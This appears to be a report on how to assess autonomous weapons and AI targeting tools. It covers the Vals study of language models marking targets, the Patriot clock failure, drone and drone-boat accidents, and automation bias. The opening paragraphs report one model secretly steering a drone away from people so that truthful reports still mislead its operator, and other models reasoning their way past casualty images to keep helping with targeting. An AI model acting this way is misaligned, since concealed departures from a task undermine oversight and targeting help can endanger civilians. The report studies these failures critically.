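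Bloomberg's account of this test is probably mistaken on one point. It lists "not overthink safety" and "just report" among the prompts that the researchers used to persuade the models. Vals's report presents both phrases as text that two models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, generated in their reasoning after receiving an image of casualties. By Vals's account, then, these models produced their own justification for continuing.

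Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behaved in a way that would be harder to notice. When the test also let the model choose where the drone went next, it began sending the drone only to places without people. Its reports could all be true and still lead an operator to conclude wrongly that the area was empty. No assessor can approve a system that departs from its task without telling its operator, even if sparing people in this way may seem preferable to helping with strikes on them. In a search for wounded soldiers, the same behavior would keep the drone from finding them.

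### What the study leaves open

The study involved no weapons. Jaff and Ozerov did not evaluate compliance with the laws of war or performance in real US military work, and they left out the legal checks and human review that real targeting includes. Most of the drone images were synthetic. The results also do not explain the actual strike on the school, and IBTimes notes that they do not establish that any of the tested models played a part in it.

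The study shows how fast a commercial model's behaviour can change between versions. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, picked out targets in 6 per cent of its responses to the satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. Vals links Anthropic's change to a new constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, which the company published in January 2026 and which lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but much else changes between versions of a model, and Vals did not test the constitution's effect separately. Whatever the cause, an assessor who approved a system built on Opus 4.5 would have to repeat the assessment for Opus 5.5.

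Vals told the developers about its results on 1 November and delayed publication by two weeks. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said the examples clearly broke its rules. It said it bans users who do such things and was already building more safeguards. It also said the study tested Claude's image recognition, not its competence in military operations. OpenAI said it prohibits the use of its public models to facilitate violence, suspends accounts that break its policies, and is developing safeguards against misuse involving drones and drone software. These replies mostly concern who may use the models and don't address how accurately the models would distinguish a school from a barracks for a customer with permission.

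Vals considers the use of language models to label training data a more immediate risk than live targeting, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*. Somebody could have a language model label large amounts of combat video, then use the labels to train a classifier small enough to fit on a drone. The classifier would learn to repeat the model's mistakes. Human labellers make some different mistakes from one another, so comparing their answers reveals doubtful cases, but one model that labels everything may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Any check on who labelled the training data therefore has to cover software too.

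### Measuring reliability over many runs

An average score does not show how errors are spread across runs. Suppose two models each read 100 target files five times, and both are right 70 per cent of the time. Model A is right about the same 70 files in every run and wrong about the other 30. Model B has a 70 per cent chance of being right about any file in any run, so it is right all five times for only about 17 files (0.7⁵ is 0.17). Taking the majority of its five answers raises model B's accuracy to about 84 per cent. A majority vote does not improve model A's accuracy, but testers can find out which kinds of file it gets wrong and avoid using it for those.

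Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, so two trials picked at random would agree only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two coin tosses. Taking a majority vote across runs makes errors more frequent when a model is wrong more often than right. If every run had the same 69 per cent chance of marking the school, the majority of five runs would mark it 82 per cent of the time.

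In the Vals trials, the researchers sometimes asked for coordinates, sometimes asked for boxes, and sometimes limited the answer to three targets, which may explain some of the variation in the results. An assessor should first repeat one exact request many times to measure consistency, then reword it without changing its meaning to measure robustness. If the model's output includes a confidence level, the assessor can check its calibration with the method used for classifiers.

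These measures matter more for an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps and acts on its own earlier output. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time and one wrong step spoils the result, a 20-step task succeeds only 67 per cent of the time. The severity of errors matters as well as their frequency, because an agent that misspells a village's name does less harm than one that directs a strike at the village.

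*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) includes severity in its test of models acting as military agents in simulated conflicts. It measures how often a model targets civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses. It also measures the average and highest civilian casualty values of the strikes, which indicate how much civilian harm a model tolerates. The highest value is useful because a low average can hide one catastrophic choice. In 90 simulated crises, all three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so the figures should not be taken to describe today's models, although the measures still apply to them. A simulation may also leave out legal advisers and other checks.

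Clean test data can also hide differences between models. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of intelligence targeting that used invented social media posts. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on easy and medium samples but fell behind when the posts contained more noise and the people of interest hid their activities better. Anthropic calls the results suggestive because the posts were not fully realistic. The results still give assessors a reason to test models on material as messy as real intelligence files.

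### The dispute over reliability

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over terms of use and other issues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. But he also said that such weapons may prove critical for national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable.

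The Pentagon's AI strategy singles out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, for battlefield use, according to Opinio Juris. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the US government would have used its powers to keep the model until a replacement was ready. Anthropic's models are no longer on defence platforms, except for some intelligence work, while OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed to supply theirs for classified use. A Pentagon official declined to comment on the Vals study but said that the department was committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs. The official did not give the error rates needed to judge whether that verification is good enough.

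The dispute concerns only general-purpose models. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Many of those weapons rely on written rules that a reviewer can read. Transformer points out that general-purpose models have had no preparation for combat comparable to the years of driving data and testing behind Waymo's cars. Cummings's argument from self-driving cars therefore applies more strongly to a model trained for conversation and programming.

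Khlaaf thinks Anthropic draws its line in the wrong place, because models that are too unreliable for autonomous weapons are also too unreliable for decision support. She is right that a model makes the same mistakes whether a person or a weapon receives its output. The two uses differ only if the person has the time and information to find those mistakes. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, said in Scientific American that people who decide on the final list of targets provide the supervision he wants, but that how thoroughly they examine each target is a separate question. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 suggestions in a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Three people would have less than a minute and a half for each suggestion, which would remove most of the difference between the two uses.

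### Using a model to look for mistakes

The same models might prevent some errors if they checked targets instead of proposing them. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, the main failures reported in the investigation of the Minab strike were that others had missed an analyst's note and that computer systems did not exchange information. A language model could read every document linked to a target and flag contradictions, such as a building listed as a barracks but identified as a school in a later note.

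Errors in this role do less damage. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target files contain a warning that staff have overlooked, and that a model flags 80 per cent of those files and 5 per cent of the rest. Staff then reread 65 files and find 16 real problems. The 49 false alarms take up their time but endanger nobody, because the model can only raise objections, not add targets. Of the four bad files the model misses, two get through if staff keep checking unflagged files and catch half of the remaining problems, but all four get through if staff stop checking because the model raised no objection.

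A model cannot find a note that nobody has entered into the system, and it may invent a contradiction or overlook a real one. For each objection, it should name the document and quote the exact passage so that a person can check it in seconds. The assessor can test the model on old target files with known errors, including some in badly scanned or vaguely worded notes, and count the errors it finds and its false alarms. Staff should review the same files without the model, because a tool that finds 16 of 20 errors adds little if staff already find 15.

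## Checking guidance, software and connected systems

Only two of the six steps of an attack involve recognizing a target. A weapon can recognize everything correctly and still fail because its clock drifts, it does not steer clear of a building, a part breaks or another machine sends it a wrong command. Engineers can inspect the hardware and hand-written code where many of these faults occur, but they do not always find or repair the faults in time. In the best-documented case, the US Army had evidence of a software error two weeks before an attack in which 28 soldiers died.

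### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence missile battery guarding the air base there never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

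A Patriot radar first searches the whole width of its beam. When the radar detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. The radar then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud and can launch missiles. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer ignores the Scud.

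The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the stored value was too small by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰. The calculated time therefore fell behind by about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth of a second:

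time lost = number of tenths × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰

After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second and lost 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this error shifted the range gate.

| Hours running | Time lost (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 per cent after 8 hours, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so the system would fail after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours, which would shift the gate by 250 per cent. The distances in the table assume a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift at Dhahran would be about 575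 metres, still four times the limit.

Skeel noticed that this error should have been harmless. If the radar detects a missile after 360,000 seconds and looks again one second later, subtracting 0.3433 seconds from both times still leaves an interval of one second. But programmers had recently added a more accurate way of converting the clock's count, to help the Patriot track fast missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an uncorrected time from a corrected one and get an interval of 1.3433 seconds, so it looked for the missile too far along its path. In this respect the partial repair was worse than no repair. A reviewer who read only the new code would have missed the fault, which was in the old code that didn't use it.

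The battery was also operating under conditions it was not designed for. Its designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours. At Dhahran it stayed in one place for days, facing missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

The Army had enough information to prevent the failure. Its Patriot office received the Israeli measurements on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not specify a number of hours, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They had not used the Israeli figure to calculate the 20-hour limit. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after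 the attack.

The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but firing might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The lesson for an assessor is to find the longest time anyone has run the whole system without a restart, and to state that time in hours as the limit in the user's instructions. The Army ran such an endurance test only after the war.

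### The drone that struck a wall

In the Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026, people sent a Russian drone to a petrol station, and the drone's software reportedly chose what to hit there. Tom's Hardware reported that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the station, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48.

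A better classifier would probably not have saved them, because the failure was in the guidance. Investigators have not publicly explained why the drone hit the building. It may have flown too low, lost track of its position or turned too late. A small fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop or turn sharply. At 30 metres per second, banked at 45 degrees, it flies a circle with a radius of about 92 metres. If it starts that turn 50 metres from a wall, it moves only about 15 metres sideways before reaching the wall, which may not be enough to miss an apartment block.

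The evidence that this drone chose its own aim point comes from several places, and outsiders have confirmed only part of it.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia computer modules in two drones from other attacks | New York Times reporters photographed them and Nvidia identified them | Russian drones of this kind carry a computer that could run recognition software |
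| No antennas, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian officials | Nobody was steering the drones by radio |
| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | The drone could navigate by landmarks |
| Code that lists types of target, including propane tanks | Ukrainian officials | The software could select an object by itself |
| Propane tanks as the aim point on 6 July | Inference by officials and drone experts | The software made the final choice in this attack |

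Most other accounts rely on the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), which says only that the tanks were "most likely" the target. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

A missing antenna does not prove that a drone selects its own targets, because it could be following a planned route. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the Times report, includes the argument that a drone following a planned route would not need an Nvidia chip. But comparing live video with the terrain images stored in the same module also takes computing power, so the chip would be useful even in a drone that only navigates. The list of target types is much stronger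 evidence that the drone selects its own targets. Independent experts could settle most of the doubt by examining a copy of the module's contents.

People have also read too much into the description of this strike as a "first". Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds her condition that the findings be confirmed. Her statement does not cover soldiers or other countries' weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and landmines, also autonomous weapons, have killed civilians for generations.

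If the guidance had worked, the drone would still have hit a civilian petrol station. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. The strike also shows that assessing only the target is not enough, because people along the approach are at risk too. The assessor needs to know where the weapon may come down if it goes off course, and whether its warhead will explode there.

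### A runaway gun

In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports pointed to a possible computer fault, while a military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, and the cause is still disputed. The accident is therefore poor evidence about software, though people often cite it as a case of a robot weapon firing on its own side.

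A recording of every command and every barrel movement can settle this kind of dispute. If the barrels turn without a command, investigators should look at the mechanism. If they turn after a command, investigators should find out whether the command came from the software or a person. Patriot missile systems had no built-in recorders in 1991. US commanders decided against attaching external ones because they feared these might shut the system down, so the Army relied on recordings from Israel.

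Some protections work whatever causes a failure. A strong metal stop keeps a gun's barrels from turning towards the crew whether the fault is in a computer, a gear or an operator's instructions. An assessor should check which of a weapon's safety limits are physical and which exist only in the software that might fail.

### Boats that moved when they should have stayed still

The drone boats in the US Navy's 2025 accidents were part of a programme to build fleets that could fight without human command, though the accidents involved no live weapons. On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour in California when the drone's engine started. The drone sped past the support boat, capsized it and threw its captain into the water. He was not seriously hurt.

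Explanations of the accident became more detailed over time. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on, but did not say whether it came from a person or a technical fault. In August, an unnamed source told Reuters that both software failures and human error were involved, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and another company's autonomy software. Katrina Manson, the journalist who also wrote about Maven, writes in a book quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock on the drone's autonomy mode.

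In that mode, the software had to keep the drone at least 80 metres from every other object. This rule is sensible at sea, but the drone was still tied to the vessel towing it. If the rope was shorter than 80 metres, the drone could not move far enough away. It accelerated, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the support boat. Manson writes that it then turned back towards the capsized boat at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his own boat between them.

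The operator's slip and the distance rule were each manageable, and the tow rope was ordinary equipment, but together they were dangerous. Assessors can look for dangerous combinations by listing the conditions that matter. Here, the boat is either tied or free, the lock is on or off, the autonomy mode is on or off, and the engine is in neutral or in gear. That makes 2⁴, or 16, combinations, few enough for someone to consider each one and notice that a tied boat must never enter autonomy mode. Twenty such conditions would make more than a million combinations, too many to review by hand.

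After the accident, engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made the boats clearly display their current mode. L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, said the operator did not work for it and that the software had proven able to control a mix of platforms. Even if the operator made the first mistake, a system in which one wrong message can set a towed boat in motion also has a design fault.

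A few weeks later, in another Navy test, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that rival companies made the two boats and that the Pentagon afterwards paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

### Anduril's failed tests

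The Navy had already seen that stopping can create a hazard. In May 2025 it was trying to launch 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, the autonomy software of the US weapons company Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped. The idle boats were in the path of other vessels, so crews worked through the night to tow them away.

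Going idle after an error is a common safety measure. But here it created a new danger, as pulling over did with the Cruise taxi, because a boat without power drifts and other vessels can run into it. The right response to an error may also change during a mission.

Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there was "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The sailors and the Navy may both be right, since people can handle a dangerous situation well enough to prevent injuries.

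Anduril's aircraft have failed in tests too. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky describes an Altius drone that fell out of control from 2.4 kilometres over a US Air Force base in Florida, and another that spiralled down and crashed. A Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, fell to the ground during army training in Germany in January 2025. These reports do not establish a common cause, and none involves a mistaken target.

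DroneXL (2025) reports that the company called the incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments. The company also argued that failures are an essential and unavoidable part of development. It is fair to say that a good weapon can fail tests, since demanding tests will break some prototypes and a perfect record may only mean that the tests were easy.

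But Anduril gave no success rate, so a buyer cannot judge from its answer how reliable the product is. If 2 of 300 flights ended in a crash, the failure rate would be below 1 per cent, and if 30 did, it would be 10 per cent. The company did not say which is closer. An assessor should ask for every test of the current version, including the failures, with the cause of each failure and the test that confirmed the repair. The 2,000 hours are less useful if most of them came from earlier versions or gentle conditions.

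### Accidents that grow out of the system

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that serious accidents are unavoidable with some technologies, and he called such accidents "normal accidents". The technologies he had in mind are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, as the plant at Three Mile Island was.

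Tight coupling requires central control, because small faults spread quickly and everyone has to respond in a planned way, but complexity requires local control, because only people close to the machinery can work out what is happening. An organization cannot fully do both, so Perrow's followers expect some accidents even when everybody does a good job. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) gives the example of a false alert in 1979, when US computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack and the United States began preparing to retaliate. According to Ding, somebody had loaded training data into the system at the same time as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station.

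Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied the theory to weapons. He assumed that an autonomous weapon would do its job under most conditions, perhaps better than a person, and studied what would happen in the remaining cases. In his view, more testing makes failures rarer, but there are too many possible interactions inside a complex weapon, and between the weapon and its surroundings, to test them all.

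He therefore judged weapons by their damage potential, the harm a weapon could do between the start of a failure and the moment a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous the task is, where the weapon performs it and how long the correction takes. Suppose a fault makes a weapon attack a wrong target every ten seconds. It makes six wrong attacks if somebody can stop it after a minute, but it may make 40 if it carries 40 munitions and nobody can stop it. The fault is equally probable in both cases, so a failure rate alone would not distinguish them.

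This gives an assessor something practical to change even when the fault is unknown. An armed force can load fewer munitions, shorten the time the weapon is active, or make it wait for a new instruction after each attack. The drone-boat accidents fit the theory fairly well, because a slip, a rope and a distance rule combined within three minutes. The Dhahran failure fits it badly, because the error grew slowly over four days and specialists already understood that long running times moved the range gate.

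### One fault in every unit

Soldiers usually make different mistakes from one another, so if one gunner misjudges a distance, the next may get it right. Weapons of the same type run copies of the same software, so a condition that causes one to fail can cause all of them to fail. Scharre warned that large numbers of an army's autonomous weapons could fail at once and might attack its own forces. In the example above, 50 identical weapons in the same conditions could make 2,000 wrong attacks before they ran out of munitions.

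Units running the same software can fail at different times because their conditions may differ. Every Patriot with the same software version had the same clock error, but only those that ran long enough lost their targets, so the error went unnoticed in many others. A fleet's good record may only mean that no unit has yet met the condition that causes the failure.

Identical software also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every copy. When Israeli crews found the shift in their range gates, their measurements applied to every other battery. Retraining one crew, by contrast, does not correct a human error in the others. Crews lose this advantage if the warning arrives late or omits the figure they need.

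A software update sent to every weapon at once can repair an old fault in all of them, but may also introduce a new one. An armed force can install the update on a few weapons first, test them under realistic conditions, and keep the previous version ready. It should also be able to ground every weapon running a particular version, so it needs to know which version each one has.

Another protection is to use software from different makers. The Navy's drone boats ran software from either L3Harris or Anduril, so a fault in one product would not necessarily have stopped the boats that used the other. But using two suppliers creates more connections between products that different engineers designed, and Reuters's source blamed the accidents partly on a breakdown at such a connection. Two products can also share a component or a mistaken assumption, so the assessor has to check how different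 they are.

### Organizations that seldom have accidents

Some researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. They study what they call high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous and complicated machinery for years with few serious accidents. Their main military examples are the US Navy's submarines and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. According to Ding's summary of this research, such organizations defer to experienced operators, work hard to learn from failures and move authority up or down as the situation requires. Moving authority in this way addresses Perrow's dilemma, because the organization does not have to choose permanently between central and local control.

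This shows that complexity and tight coupling do not always lead to frequent disasters. The example is harder to apply to autonomous weapons, because experienced operators keep a system safe partly by departing from procedure when it does not fit, and no such person is aboard a munition after launch. Carrier crews also practise with the same equipment day after day, which the operators of a single-use munition cannot do. The crews' habits can still help before launch and between missions, when a crew that reports every odd reading and a commander who grounds a weapon because of one may catch a fault that testers missed.

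Ding argues that both theories start too late, because they concentrate on how armed forces operate a system. By then, contractors and procurement officials have made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90 per cent of those decisions came at the early concept stage.

The US military has usually bought software in fixed stages, an approach called the waterfall model. The military writes the requirements, and the contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the system. Users often see it only near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because the controls may be confusing, developers don't learn how crews will use the system, and redesign costs too much by the time users point out a hazard. An engineering psychologist told him that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it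 could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding tests his theory on four cases. They include the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and a successful case, in which the US Air Force updated software during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. These cases can show how early decisions contribute to accidents, but not what share of accidents those decisions cause.

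Ding also uses Dhahran as an illustration. He is right that developers who had known how crews used the Patriot would have expected long running times, but he goes too far in claiming that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure. GAO's account suggests that it could have. Staff who took the Israeli warning seriously could have calculated the 20-hour limit, put it in the message of 21 February and told crews to restart their computers every few hours. Ding says that the Army did not give the correction priority, whereas officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport had delayed it. In either case, crews could have restarted their computers while they waited for the correction.

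His preferred remedy is to develop software in short rounds, with users involved from the start. The Pentagon described its drone-boat tests as a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry". The tests still produced accidents, but the boats were unarmed and the tests led to changes within months, as early trials should. Short rounds also produce many versions. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, and one of the changes made to adapt it to fast missiles left the time conversion only partly corrected. Hand-written code therefore needs new tests after every update, just as a retrained classifier does.

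To judge how well a maker and an armed force handle such faults, an assessor can check the dates in their files. For each fault a crew reports, the files should include the dates when the report was made, the correction was ready and each unit installed it. At Dhahran, the correction took five days to write and ten more to arrive.

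## Judging whether a human supervisor can catch the errors

Armed forces often answer doubts about targeting software by pointing to the people who supervise it. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war with Iran, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). His statement establishes that a person is present, but it doesn't show that the person could notice a mistake and stop the attack.

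To catch errors, supervisors need time to examine the target. They need information from outside the system, because someone who sees only the weapon's blurred video has no better evidence than the classifier had. They need to know how the system tends to fail, so they can tell which outputs deserve a closer look. They also need authority to refuse, which requires a working means of stopping the weapon and superiors who will accept the delay.

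Autonomous weapons make it hard for an operator to catch an error and stop the attack in time. If a munition reports its chosen target from 1,500 metres away and flies at 50 metres per second, its operator has 30 seconds to object. If ten munitions report at once, the operator has three seconds for each, less any delay in the datalink. If an enemy jams the link, the operator cannot stop any of them.

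Few autonomous attacks are on record, so the best evidence about human supervision comes from systems that give people more control than autonomous weapons do. Trained crews using those systems have shot down an airliner and friendly aircraft, even though they could have held their fire.

### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the US warship Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and matches weapons to them, recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. *Machine Failing* examines several explanations for this discrepancy.

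Whether a supervisor can catch an error depends partly on the display. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. An operator who read 7,000 feet, turned to another task and then read 8,000 feet had to remember the first number to know that the aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of the rate of change.

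Another possibility is that the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis gave each aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was 4474. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, suggests in her reconstruction that the system automatically changed this to 4131, a number that another US ship had entered, and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have seen the Navy aircraft descending. A third explanation is that operators misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

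Investigators at the time put more weight on psychology, arguing that a crew expecting an attack had unconsciously fitted the evidence to that expectation. Later studies instead attributed the error to too much information and awkward displays. Each cause calls for a different fix. An arrow showing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending would help an operator who misremembers altitudes. But an operator looking at the wrong aircraft would have seen the arrow point down, and needed a warning that the track number had changed.

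The captain had full authority to hold fire, and about four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on the radar and the decision to shoot. That was short, but long enough to read an altitude correctly. The crew mainly lacked information in a usable form and practice with the system under stress. US government auditors found that crews in Aegis sea tests could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come, so the tests had not prepared anyone for an ambiguous aircraft. Ding doubts that even a very experienced crew would have coped well with the displays in combat.

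Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's altitude, and the crew would have had good reason to wait if they had relied on it, so they did not err by trusting the machine too much. An assessor therefore has to check whether supervisors can find and understand correct output as well as reject incorrect output.

### Patriots and friendly aircraft

In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the system made errors and its crews accepted them. On 23 March, early in the Iraq War, a US Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without killing anyone. About a week later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

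The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and would therefore have threatened the Patriot's crew. The crew should have had an independent check, because military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio query, but this identification failed. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

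Testers had already found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault, and the Army did not cover it in operator training. Pilots knew something was wrong, because Patriot radars locked on to them so often that they feared flying nearby. The crews were relatively inexperienced and relied heavily on the system's output. They had the authority to refuse to fire, but they had little time, no working second source of information and no reason to suspect this particular error.

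The F/A-18 accident began differently, with a false ballistic missile track. Two Patriot radars could produce such a track when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that officers had told the crew only to make its launchers ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. Requiring a separate launch command would have prevented the automatic launch, although a crew that believed the missile was real might have given the command anyway.

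The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the identification equipment performed poorly and that training exercises had already revealed this. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had produced a robust fix. It also described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. This made sense for the mass missile attacks the designers had in mind, but in Iraq the Patriots encountered nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

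Enemy targets were so rare compared with friendly flights that even a very accurate system would have been dangerous to its own side. If all those flights had passed a Patriot and the system had mistaken three aircraft for threats, its error rate would have been 0.007 per cent. Yet the three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements. The error rate per encounter was higher, because most flights probably never came near a battery. A crew that knew how rare enemy targets were would have had reason to doubt any alarm that was not clearly a missile.

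John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the accidents to decisions designers, testers and commanders made years earlier. The Patriot's automatic modes worked well in ordinary conditions but needed people to intervene in extreme ones, and nobody tested early on whether people could. After the accidents, the laboratory began studying how alert the operators had been. It eventually expanded the study to cover 20 years of the system's development, and warned against putting too much blame on the operators.

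The Board recommended giving operators more control over firing. Ding objects that this would have achieved little, because the crews had neither the time nor the information to overrule the system's classification. He is right about the Tornado, because a crew with one minute and a failed identification check would still have been guessing, even with complete control.

### Experiments on automation bias

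The Patriot crews' reliance on their system is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested whether people catch a computer aid's errors. Students in a simulated flight task had to watch several gauges and respond to certain events. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to these events and recommended a response. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid facing the same events. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges showed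 that it was wrong and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

The students had the information and authority to ignore the aid, so a second source of information is not enough if people stop checking it. But they were students, and their mistakes had no consequences.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a task closer to air defence. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The researchers varied whether participants received advice, whether it came from a human analyst or an AI system, and the description of the adviser's reliability. Participants could then change their answers.

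In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them trust a system more without making them better at spotting its errors. However, the study measured what people already knew rather than training some of them, so it does not prove that training would produce the same pattern.

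Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated decisions about drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's advice was random, but participants reversed their choice in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

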